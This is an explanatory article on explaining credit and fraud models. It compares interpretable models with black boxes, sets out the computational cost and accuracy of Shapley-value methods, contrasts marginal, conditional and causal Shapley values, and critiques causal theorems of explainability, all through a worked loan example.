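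With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Interpretable models therefore tend to need more computation for training and less for explanation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that models built to be sparse took significantly longer to train. The extra training time is usually worthwhile for a bank that trains a model once and uses it to score thousands of people.

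### How much accuracy they cost

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent something clear, such as income. Most, but not all, recent comparisons support her.

The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, removed two survey items that often apply to people only after a diagnosis, then trained ten models to recognise which of 442,067 respondents had had a heart attack. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430 and the best black box reached 0.8440.

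The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, or about a microsecond each. The best black box, a large pretrained model for tables, took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. However, ordinary logistic regression, which is little more than a scorecard, reached 0.8405. The data apparently contained few complicated patterns, so this was an easy test for interpretable models.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. The EBM had the highest mean AUC over 40 datasets, at 0.9188, just ahead of the black boxes LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Its lead was clearer on the 16 synthetic datasets, so the three were closer to a tie on real data. Simpler models scored lower, and the two compact models the paper proposes trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

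*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model made of one smooth curve per input, and the paper describes this as a real loss of accuracy. It also found that explanations computed afterwards lost little of what the additive model would have shown. A model with one curve per input cannot represent combinations, such as low savings mattering more at low incomes. The EBM can represent some of them, which may account for part of the difference between the studies.

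Using an interpretable model therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly on most tables and noticeably on some, and nobody can reliably predict which. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models with one another on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. Rudin suggested that anyone introducing a black box should at least have to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task. This seems a modest requirement for credit scoring, since the comparison takes an analyst days and the model may run for years.

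Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a table of points per pixel explains nothing. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have large advantages for images, but she argues that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example with models that show similar known cases as the reasons for an answer. She also criticizes the usual substitute, a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output. In her example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

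Text raises a similar difficulty, because the meaning of a word in a complaint letter depends on the words around it. Rudin's experience with text is more encouraging. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from data that included free-text repair tickets, the most accurate models were sparse ones that used meaningful features the team had constructed from the raw records. Constructing those features took a lot of expert work, and it is doubtful whether this would succeed for open-ended text such as a conversation.

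### Dividing a score among its inputs

A bank that keeps its black box needs a post-hoc method, and the commonest is the Shapley value. For feature i, out of n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the bank draws the others from the population. The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

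In the loan example, there are four sets to evaluate:

| Features with the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10 |
| Income | 4 + 2 × 2.5 = 9 |
| Savings | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 |
| Both | 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 |

If the bank reveals income first, the score falls from 10 to 9 and then, with savings, to 6. If it reveals savings first, the score falls to 7 and then to 6. Income contributes −1 and savings −3 in both orders, so these are the Shapley values, and they add up to the total difference of −4.

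The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank deducted one more point from anyone who was below average on both income and savings. To keep the arithmetic simple, let absent features take their average values instead of being drawn at random. Income lowers the score by 1 point if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, because the extra deduction applies only once both are known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −1.5. The same calculation gives −3.5 for savings, so the total is −5.

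Researchers like this method because it is the only way to divide the total that meets a few mild conditions (*OperatorSHAP*, 2026). For example, a feature that never affects the score must get zero, and two features with identical effects must get equal shares.

These conditions don't determine what to put in place of an absent feature. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives a shortcut for linear formulas that sets absent features to zero, so each contribution is the weight times the value. Our applicant would get +4 for income and +2 for savings. Both numbers are correct, but they compare the applicant with someone with no income or savings, which doesn't help explain a refusal. Drawing savings from the whole population also ignores that people on low incomes tend to save less. Conditional and causal Shapley values try to take this into account.

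The main problem is the number of sets. Two features have four sets, but 30 have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At 0.1 milliseconds per model call, evaluating each set once takes roughly 30 hours. If the bank averages over 100 people drawn from the population for each set, it takes about four months. The remaining methods all avoid this calculation.

### Sampling some of the sets

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), works for any model that accepts altered inputs, but it needs a sample of ordinary cases to stand in for absent features. The method picks some of the feature sets at random, gets the model's score for each, and finds the contributions that best reproduce those scores. It gives more weight to very small and very large sets, and it forces the contributions to add up to the right total. In the loan example,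 the scores of 9 for income alone and 7 for savings alone give −1 and −3.

The running time is the number of sets sampled times the time needed to evaluate each one, and the error depends on how many sets the method samples. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) measured how many model calls KernelSHAP needed to match the paper's own, faster method. On three datasets with between 12 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 calls. Sampling each set together with its opposite, the features it leaves out, reduced this to 250 to 1,000. At 0.1 milliseconds each, 2,000 calls take a fifth of a second, which would use up the whole limit Abolfadl set for screening a payment.

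Better sampling has continued to reduce the error. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports errors ranging from 0.00023 to 0.017 across estimation methods on one language task with 14 features, although each method used 4,096 model calls. A better method can therefore help more than a faster computer, since halving the error with plain random sampling takes about four times as many calls.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked KernelSHAP against a known answer by applying it to their EBM, whose true feature importances can be read directly. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, agreement was 0.724 after KernelSHAP had explained 25 people and 0.870 after 500. Some of the shortfall must come from averaging over so few people rather than from KernelSHAP itself. But a bank that used the EBM would have the right ranking without any sampling.

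### Exact answers for trees

Many fraud and credit models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings exceed €20,000, that lead to a leaf containing a number. A program can use the trees' known structure to calculate Shapley values exactly, without calling the model repeatedly.

TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), needs the trees and a count of how many training cases took each branch. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by those counts. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the proportion of all possible feature sets that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to list them.

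The time needed to compute an explanation grows in proportion to T × L × D², for T trees with at most L leaves each and a depth of D questions. A small model with 10 trees, 40 leaves per tree and a depth of 6 requires about 14,000 basic steps, while a large one with 1,000 trees, 613 leaves per tree and a depth of 16 requires about 157 million. The model's size and depth therefore still matter when time is short.

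*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) largely removed the penalty for depth. It uses an equivalent definition of the Shapley value, which takes the average effect of adding income when every other feature is present with probability p, then averages that over all values of p from 0 to 1. With the extra deduction for being below average on both inputs, adding income changes the score by −1 − p on average, which averages to −1.5 over p, as before.

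For real trees, checking just eight values of p gave results as precise as the computer's number format allows. On 12 XGBoost models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. This version is now part of XGBoost's code, so many developers will get the improvement by updating their software.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports further speed gains on a graphics processor. Its method took 0.41 milliseconds to explain one case for a single tree with 256 leaves, compared with 1.33 for Wettenstein and colleagues' method and 2.41 for an older graphics-processor version of TreeSHAP. Production models have many more trees, but these times make it realistic to explain a payment decision while the customer waits.

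These methods are exact only for one treatment of absent features. Wettenstein and colleagues note that following the branch counts can produce different explanations for two trees that always give the same output. A bank can avoid this by filling in absent features from a real sample of applicants, but that takes much longer. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the standard software package would need several days for this with a large sample, even for shallow trees, because it compares every explained case with every member of the sample. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the package limits the sample to 100. *WOODELF-HD* presents an algorithm that was 162 times as fast as the previous best for trees of depth 15.

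### Following the slope

Neural networks have no branches to count, but a program can efficiently calculate their gradient, which is how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input. A popular method called integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference case to the actual one. For each input, it averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the change in that input. In the loan example, the gradient is 1 for income and 2 for savings everywhere. Moving from the average applicant to ours therefore gives 1 × (4 − 5) = −1 for income and 2 × (1 − 2.5) = −3 for savings.

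Integrated gradients requires access to the network's internals, but only a modest number of passes through it. In Jethani and colleagues' timings for 1,000 small images, it averaged about 55 milliseconds per image, and GradCAM, another gradient method, averaged about 23. KernelSHAP took 27 seconds per image.

Gradients measure only slopes, so they miss sudden jumps. If the bank deducts one point from anyone who is below average on both inputs, the slopes are still 1 and 2 on either side of the jump. Integrated gradients would attribute −1 and −3 to the two inputs, a total of −4, although the score fell by 5. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so the method can't be used on decision trees directly.

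### Training a second model to explain the first

The fastest general approach is to do most of the computation in advance. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP trains a second neural network, the explainer, which takes a case and outputs the contributions of all its features in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised explanation because it spreads one large computation over many later explanations.

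FastSHAP trains an explainer without showing it correct Shapley values, because calculating those is the problem the explainer is meant to solve. It repeatedly picks a case and a random set of features, and runs the explainer to get each feature's contribution. It then adds up the contributions for the features in the set and compares the total with the actual change in the model's score. Suppose the explainer outputs −2 for income and −2 for savings, and the set contains only savings. The actual change is 7 − 10 = −3, so the explainer is off by 1, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer that does best on this test outputs the true Shapley values.

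In the image experiment, training FastSHAP took 694 minutes (about eleven and a half hours), and each explanation then took about 2.4 milliseconds. FastSHAP made up for its training time after about 1,500 images compared with KernelSHAP, but it would need about two million compared with GradCAM. A hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day would therefore have little reason to choose it over GradCAM for speed alone.

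*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied the idea by training explainers for systems that choose a sequence of actions. It halved the training time by replacing a separately trained model with a single random sample.

The most relevant evidence for high-stakes decisions comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Because production systems have to respond within milliseconds, the researchers trained explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value, on four public datasets and one of real financial transactions. They describe the explainers' agreement with a long KernelSHAP run as high. For the definition with the best agreement, the explainer's top feature matched KernelSHAP's about 90 per cent of the time.

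That works well for an analyst who looks at several features at once. It works less well for a letter that has to state the principal reason for a refusal, because about one letter in ten would give a different reason than it would with the slower method. The letter doesn't have to be sent immediately, so the lender should use the slower method for it.

### What fits into a payment check

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes a limit of 10 milliseconds for scoring an in-person card payment and reports that XGBoost takes 0.6 milliseconds. The remaining 9.4 milliseconds would allow about 15 more model calls one after another, but KernelSHAP needs hundreds. Good hardware would narrow this gap by scoring many altered payments in one batch, which takes much less time per payment. Even so, TreeSHAP's successors and trained explainers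 fit within such a limit much more easily.

Most designs also avoid explaining every payment. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) proposes a system that has to respond within 50 milliseconds and calculates Shapley values only for payments it flags as suspicious. Abolfadl's prototype likewise explained only the 98 out of 2,000 simulated payments that raised an alert. On a four-core processor without a graphics card, 99 per cent of payments went through the whole process within 8 milliseconds.

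The governance proposal likewise requires explanations only for payments that score above a threshold, and calls for storing them so compliance staff can consult them on demand. The 10-millisecond limit applies to the score, so the explanation could follow a moment later, unless an analyst needs it to decide.

This is a sensible way to save time, but if a fraudulent payment gets through because the system scored it too low, the record will contain no explanation of that score. Investigators can compute one later only if the bank has kept the exact model and the data it used.

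### Unusual cases and close calls

Speed has two drawbacks, and the first is random error. Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same applicant can give slightly different numbers. This hardly matters when the contributions are −1 and −3, but if they were −2.9 and −3.1, the main reason reported for the refusal could change from one run to the next. The bank could make the result repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but this wouldn't make it more accurate. It would be better to use more model calls whenever the top reasons are close.

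The second drawback affects trained explainers, which can fail on cases unlike those in their training data. People often most need an explanation in those cases. In the dual-path design, the system flags a payment because it looks unlike normal payments, so an explainer trained mostly on normal payments would have to explain payments unlike most of its training data. Abolfadl's system had a related problem, since its highest scores went mainly to payments to new recipients, who had almost no history to cite in an explanation.

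*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this kind of failure in a small neural network. A fixed explainer became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved further from the training data. It described the network's internal patterns rather than outputting Shapley values, so the result applies to FastSHAP only by analogy.

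*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a more general point about any explanation simpler than its model. Suppose the explanation is badly wrong for 1 per cent of applicants, with an extra error of 0.5, and perfect for the rest. Its average extra error is only 0.005, which a routine test would probably miss. If 10 per cent of the bank's customers are then replaced by people from that group, perhaps because it opens a branch in a new area, the average rises about tenfold, to 0.05, although the model itself may work as well as before.

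A partial remedy is to use more computation on difficult cases. The method in *Selective Explanations* (2024) predicts which inputs the trained explainer would explain poorly, makes extra model calls for those, and combines the results with the explainer's original output. In tests on language models and tabular data, this improved the worst explanations. The difficult cases take longer, which is acceptable if the bank can hold a suspicious payment for a second but not if it must answer within 10 milliseconds.

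### Models that keep learning

Some models update themselves with every new case. They suit fraud detection because criminals change their methods once a bank starts to catch them. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* points out that this also makes old records of feature importance unreliable.

A standard way to measure a feature's overall importance to a model is to shuffle the feature's values among all the cases and see how much worse the predictions become. A model that learns from a stream has no fixed set of cases to shuffle. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) therefore replaces the feature's value in the current case with one sampled from earlier cases, and records how much the error grows. *iSAGE* (2023) applies the same approach to a measure based on Shapley values, which divides the model's overall accuracy among its features.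 For each new case, the system makes a prediction, updates the explanation, and then learns from the case.

Both methods keep a running average, which for a forgetting rate α is

new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × latest measurement.

The developer has to choose α. *iSAGE* reports results for 0.001 and 0.0005. At 0.001, if the importance of savings suddenly changes, the average covers half the distance to the new value after 693 cases. A payment network handles that many in moments, while a bank that decides 20 loans a day needs about five weeks. A higher α adapts sooner but makes the average noisier, so no setting suits both a sudden new type of fraud and a slow change in saving habits. If the measurements are independent, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the average adapt ten times as fast and roughly triples its random error.

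These measures also depend on knowing whether each prediction was right. A bank may not find out for years whether a borrower will repay, so its latest importances are based on older loans, however quickly the computer updates them.

They also don't explain any individual decision. A trained explainer has trouble keeping up with a model that continues to learn. If the model changes every hour and the explainer takes eleven hours to train, the explainer is always out of date. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP avoid this problem because they work directly on the current model.

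The explanation for an applicant's score can change later even if the model doesn't. Suppose average savings rise from 2.5 to 3 while the formula and the applicant's savings stay the same. Those savings now contribute 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 points instead of −3. To reproduce the original explanation, the bank has to keep a record of the comparison population as well as the model.

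## Causes of the model's output and causes in the world

When the fictional applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, they may want to know what in the bank's formula produced a score of 6, or why borrowers with low savings default. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

The bank can find out by experiment which inputs affected the score. If it resubmits the application with savings of 2 instead of 1 and changes nothing else, the score rises from 6 to 8, so savings affected the score. The test takes almost no time, and the bank can repeat it for any input.

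The bank can't experiment on defaults so easily. It would have to give money to randomly chosen borrowers and wait years to see who repaid, or combine its records with assumptions about why people default. The records are also incomplete, because they show repayment only for people whose loans the bank approved.

### Savings as a proxy

Suppose people mostly default because they lose their jobs, and people in insecure jobs tend to save less. Suppose also that savings themselves don't affect repayment. Savings would still help the bank predict defaults, because they are a proxy for job security, which the bank doesn't ask about on its application form.

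In that case, the lender would be right to tell the applicant that low savings led to the refusal, but wrong to say that low savings make people default. A gift of €10,000 from the applicant's aunt would raise the score without changing the risk of default. Insecure work does make people default, but it does not explain the score. If the employer made the applicant's job permanent at the same salary, the risk would fall and the score would still be 6.

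A bank that confused causes of the model's output with causes in the world might pay for a savings scheme to reduce defaults, and the scheme would fail. Proxies can also conceal discrimination. In the American practice of redlining, lenders refused credit to whole neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. A model that uses postcodes can do the same. The lender could then truthfully say that race was not an input, although race would explain much of the pattern in its refusals.

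### Three Shapley values for one refusal

Researchers disagree about how far an explanation of a model's output should account for causes in the world. The disagreement affects how to calculate Shapley values, which require the average score when the bank knows only some of the applicant's features. The bank can fill in the missing features in at least three ways.

To compare them, we need to know how much applicants differ. We assume that income has a variance of 4, so applicants typically earn about €2,000 a month more or less than the average, and that the personal factor has a variance of 1. We also assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent. As before, savings are 0.5 × income + personal factor, so their variance is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, and their covariance with income is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

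Marginal Shapley values, the version calculated earlier, fill in the missing feature from the whole population, regardless of the known feature's value. They were −1 for income and −3 for savings.

To compute conditional Shapley values, the bank predicts the missing feature from the known one. People with an income of 4 have average savings of 2, so the score based on income alone is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. To predict income from savings, the bank divides the covariance by the variance of savings, which gives 2 / 2 = 1. This means that people with €10,000 less in savings earn €1,000 less a month on average. Savings of 1 are 1.5 below average, so the bank predicts an income of 3.5 and a score of 3.5 + 2 × 1 = 5.5.

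Causal Shapley values use the structural causal model. Setting everyone's income to 4 would bring average savings down to 2, so the score would again be 8. Setting everyone's savings to 1 would leave income at 5, because savings don't cause income in this example, so the score would be 7.

| Shapley value | Score if only income is known | Score if only savings are known | Contribution of income | Contribution of savings |
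|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 9 | 7 | −1 | −3 |
| Conditional | 8 | 5.5 | −0.75 | −3.25 |
| Causal | 8 | 7 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Each pair of contributions adds up to the same −4. The conditional figure for income is the average of −2, its effect on the score if it comes first, and +0.5, its effect if it comes second. The second effect is positive because the bank predicted an income of 3.5 after seeing savings of 1, and this applicant earns 4.

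In the causal version, income lowers the score by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is −1.5. Of this, −1 is the direct effect of income in the formula and −0.5 is its indirect effect through savings.

### The case for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers somebody enters into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but an experimenter can enter anything. Typing a 4 into the income box doesn't change the savings box, so the known income shouldn't influence how the experimenter fills in savings. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

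A model that copies its first input and ignores its second illustrates the problem with conditional values. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional values attribute 0.25 to each input, although the model never uses the second. Marginal values attribute 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the right answer to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average. The marginal values came closer to it. But for a linear model this answer is the marginal Shapley value, so the test is circular. The argument about the boxes on the form is more convincing.

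Lundberg and Lee used conditional averages to define the values that KernelSHAP estimates. In practice, KernelSHAP averages over the unknown features without conditioning on the known ones, because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the definition should have used this simpler average too.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that this shortcut creates people who can't exist. In census data, for example, it can combine "never married" with "husband". They therefore used conditional values to explain a neural network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Marginal values showed the network relying more on marital status than on a separate entry for relationship. Conditional values gave the two equal weight because they are so closely correlated. Conditional values are useful for finding out what information the network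 uses, but they hide which entry it uses more.

Frye and colleagues then restricted the calculation to orders in which known causes come before their effects. If income always comes before savings, the applicant's income and savings each contribute −2. In the census data, they put age, sex, native country and race ahead of everything else. Sex, which had a small conditional value, now had the largest value because it helped predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They attributed roughly 3 per cent of the model's accuracy to it, which is substantial given that always guessing the more common outcome would be right 76 per cent of the time.

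Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the version with interventions in *Causal Shapley Values*. They explained a model's predictions of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., for two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 hires for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal values were similar for both days and put most of the weight on temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, while the causal values gave weight to both season and temperature.

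Restricting the order also makes the result sensitive to assumed causal links that have no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated switches is on. When the output is 1, each switch normally gets a value of ¼. If we assume that the first switch causes the second, even with a strength of zero, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, while the causal values stay the same.

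These papers disagree partly because they answer different questions. The Court of Justice requires the bank to show which procedure it actually applied, so the bank should report −1 and −3. Conditional values are more useful to an auditor looking for proxies, since even a feature that the formula leaves out can receive one. Causal values suit an applicant who wants to know how much a low income contributed to the refusal, including by keeping savings down.

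None of these versions explains why people default. The causal version accounts for how income affects savings, but it still divides up the bank's score. If savings are only a proxy for job security, −2.5 is correct for the score but doesn't show whether saving more would make the applicant a safer borrower.

### Objections to all three

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model treats impossible cases. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender takes the ratio from other applicants, it will rarely match the applicant's income and debt. The model never saw such a mismatch in training, so its output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the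 explanation.

A dishonest lender can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

Conditional values avoid impossible cases but require a model of how all the features are related, which is usually more than the bank knows. They also change when the bank lists the same information twice. Suppose the form records savings once in euros and once in cents, while every applicant's score stays the same. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula for duplicate features, income's contribution then shrinks from −0.75 to −0.33, and each savings entry gets −1.83.

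That matters if one of the duplicates is sensitive. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers because one auditor counted a trait and its perfect proxy separately. Putting causes before effects would solve this problem, but they object that the results then depend heavily on what the analyst already believes about the causes.

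Some critics reject Shapley values more broadly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some models, an input that is irrelevant to a prediction has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. The proof does not show how common such models are among those that banks use. The argument about causes also continues. For example, *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measures of feature importance need causal context.

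A bank that reports Shapley values should at least say which version it used. If its letter lists only "income: −1", the reader can't tell whether that figure includes the effect of income on savings.

### Does every explanation need a causal model?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that disputes like this persist because researchers have neglected the causal model behind the system they want to explain. He groups the aims of explainable AI under six questions, which the loan example can illustrate.

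| Karimi's question | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Why do income and savings rise together? |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | What determines the personal factor? |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | How does the score follow from income and savings? |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | What happens between input and score, if the model is a neural network? |
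| Why did the model make this decision? | Why did this applicant score 6? |
| Why would the decision differ with another input? | What would the score have been with an income of 5? |

Karimi's sufficiency theorem states that anyone who has the complete, true structural causal model can answer all six questions. The theorem assumes that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, that no unmeasured factor influences several variables, and that the background factors are well defined. The proof uses the same steps as the earlier loan calculations and leaves little to dispute.

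His more ambitious necessity theorem holds that a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the distribution of the background factors, cannot yield correct answers to all six questions. If so, nobody could fully explain a system without knowing its true causal model.

The theorem adds nothing to its premises, which are a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. He also assumes that the questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. A wrong model must therefore differ from the true one on at least one answer, and by the definition that answer is wrong.

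The assumption would therefore need a strong defence. Karimi's appendix points out that two models with different arrows can fit the same records but will predict different results for some intervention. This is a good defence when the arrows differ, but it doesn't cover models that differ only in their units. If we measure the personal factor in units twice as large, the equation becomes savings = 0.5 × income + 2 × personal factor, and the applicant's factor becomes −0.5 instead of −1. The equation and the distribution have both changed, but every prediction about income, savings and scores is the same. Either the assumption fails for this pair, or a complete answer has to include the correct units for an unobservable quantity.

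The theorem also doesn't show which of the six questions a wrong model produces incorrect answers to. Someone who asks only how the bank's formula works may never encounter the error. For that question, Karimi's proof raises the possibility that a hidden factor influences both inputs and outputs. This could mislead someone who only observes the system, but the bank can enter any inputs it likes and observe the outputs.

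Karimi distinguishes the model's own causal structure from the world's, and counts tracing the computations inside a neural network as discovering the model's structure. But the theorems refer to a single true causal model, which blurs the distinction. This matters for the last question in the table. The answer is 7 if only the entry on the form changes, which can be worked out without a causal model of the world, and 8 if the applicant had really earned more, which requires one.

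Karimi anticipates the objection that his result is a tautology and replies that it defines an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given task. Researchers almost never have that classifier, but it sets the limit they try to approach.

A bank can compare two predictors by testing both on new applicants, even if it doesn't know the ideal one. It usually has no similar test for two causal models of how people save, unless it can run an experiment. So Karimi's ideal clarifies what a complete answer would be, but it doesn't provide the measure of progress he hopes for.

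He also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases, and that how much causal knowledge a person needs depends on what they want to do. This position is more defensible than the necessity theorem, and it supports his practical recommendation to state causal assumptions openly and use approximate models where the true one is unavailable.

### Why causal graphs are hard to learn

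A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. Computing causal Shapley values, or predicting what would happen if an applicant earned more, requires at least part of this graph. Researchers have developed algorithms to infer the graph from data, but several graphs often fit the same data.

Suppose the bank has records of income and savings that follow the distributions above. Income may cause savings, as in the example, but savings might instead cause income, perhaps because people with savings can afford training. Or wealthy parents might increase both. With normal distributions and linear equations, all three explanations can produce exactly the same records, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is true.

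The explanation depends on which causal structure is assumed. If income causes savings, the causal Shapley values are −1.5 for income and −2.5 for savings. If savings cause income, they are −0.25 and −3.75. If a common cause explains the whole connection, changing one does not affect the other, so the values are −1 and −3. Conditional Shapley values are −0.75 and −3.25 in all three cases, which is why Heskes and colleagues criticise them for failing to distinguish between causal structures.

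A third variable sometimes helps algorithms work out which way some arrows in a causal graph point. If two unrelated causes have the same effect, they become related among cases where that effect occurred, and algorithms look for this pattern. A bank can create the pattern by accident when it approves loans. Approved applicants with low incomes must have high savings, so the link between income and savings is weaker among approved applicants than in the population. An algorithm that used only the bank's loan book could therefore draw the wrong graph.

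Hidden common causes create a similar problem. If parents' wealth affects both income and savings but the bank never records it, an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden causes may draw an arrow between income and savings where none exists. Many algorithms also assume that variables with no statistical relationship have no causal one. This assumption fails if two effects cancel out, for example if people who earn more save more from their salary but spend the extra savings on buying a home.

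The number of variables is also a problem, since ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without cycles. Karimi notes that finding the right one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He also says the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of variables. That is probably too pessimistic when each variable has only a few direct causes, but real datasets can still be far too small.

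In 2019, Frye and colleagues wrote that the full causal model is very rarely available in machine learning, where data often have hundreds or thousands of features. They also wrote that causal discovery methods varied widely in performance. Seven years later, Karimi listed much the same obstacles.

Partial causal knowledge is easier to get. For example, people know without an algorithm that age can affect education but not the reverse. Heskes and colleagues' method requires only a rough causal order, plus a judgment about whether features at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. The bank could also calculate the values for every plausible graph. In the loan example, income's contribution ranges from −0.25 to −1.5, but savings lowered the score more than income under all three graphs, so the bank can state that conclusion without knowing which graph is right.

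### Causes that people have names for

So far, the inputs have been things an applicant recognises, such as savings. But a neural network's inputs may be thousands of pixels or bank transactions. As Karimi points out, even a perfect causal model of pixels would be little help until somebody translated it into terms people use. Developers therefore train networks to output human concepts, such as "turning left" or "has a yellow belly", along with their predictions.

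A network can correctly report that a concept is present without using that concept to produce its output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that reports "has red plumage" for every cardinal but recognises the species by its crest. The explanation looks right, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict how the classifier will handle a bird with faded feathers.

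Their system, CCW-Net, replaces the final stage of an existing network with two components. The first turns the network's internal numbers into a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction indicates how it is present. The second component calculates the output from these vectors alone, so the input can't influence the output by any other route.

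The usual training objective rewards accurate outputs and accurate concepts. Rountree and colleagues add terms for causal effects. Under these terms, replacing an absent concept's vector with one that represents its presence should leave the output unchanged. The concepts that are present should together produce the right output, and their separate contributions should add up. An optional term prevents a single concept from accounting for the whole output. Another model provides the replacement vectors by learning what each concept's vector looks like when the concept is present and when it is absent.

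For the two control tasks, the researchers tested the result on pairs of similar situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing or diving. They swapped the concept vectors between the two situations, measured how far each swap moved the output, and averaged over all swap orders, which again gives a Shapley value. They also calculated how much of the effect came from concepts that were present. For birds, they instead removed one concept at a time.

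| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal training terms | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft in a simulator | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving in a racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying 200 species of bird | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The comparison networks recognised the concepts well but did badly on this test. In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are always present, so a network that spread the effect evenly across all four would score 50 per cent. The comparison network scored no higher, although it identified its two pairs of concepts with 91.2 and 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accurate concept recognition is therefore poor evidence that a network uses those concepts.

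Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture. The causal training terms added 6.4 percentage points in the aircraft task and 2.3 in the racing game, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. In further tests, the terms helped more when each concept was represented by 16 numbers instead of one.

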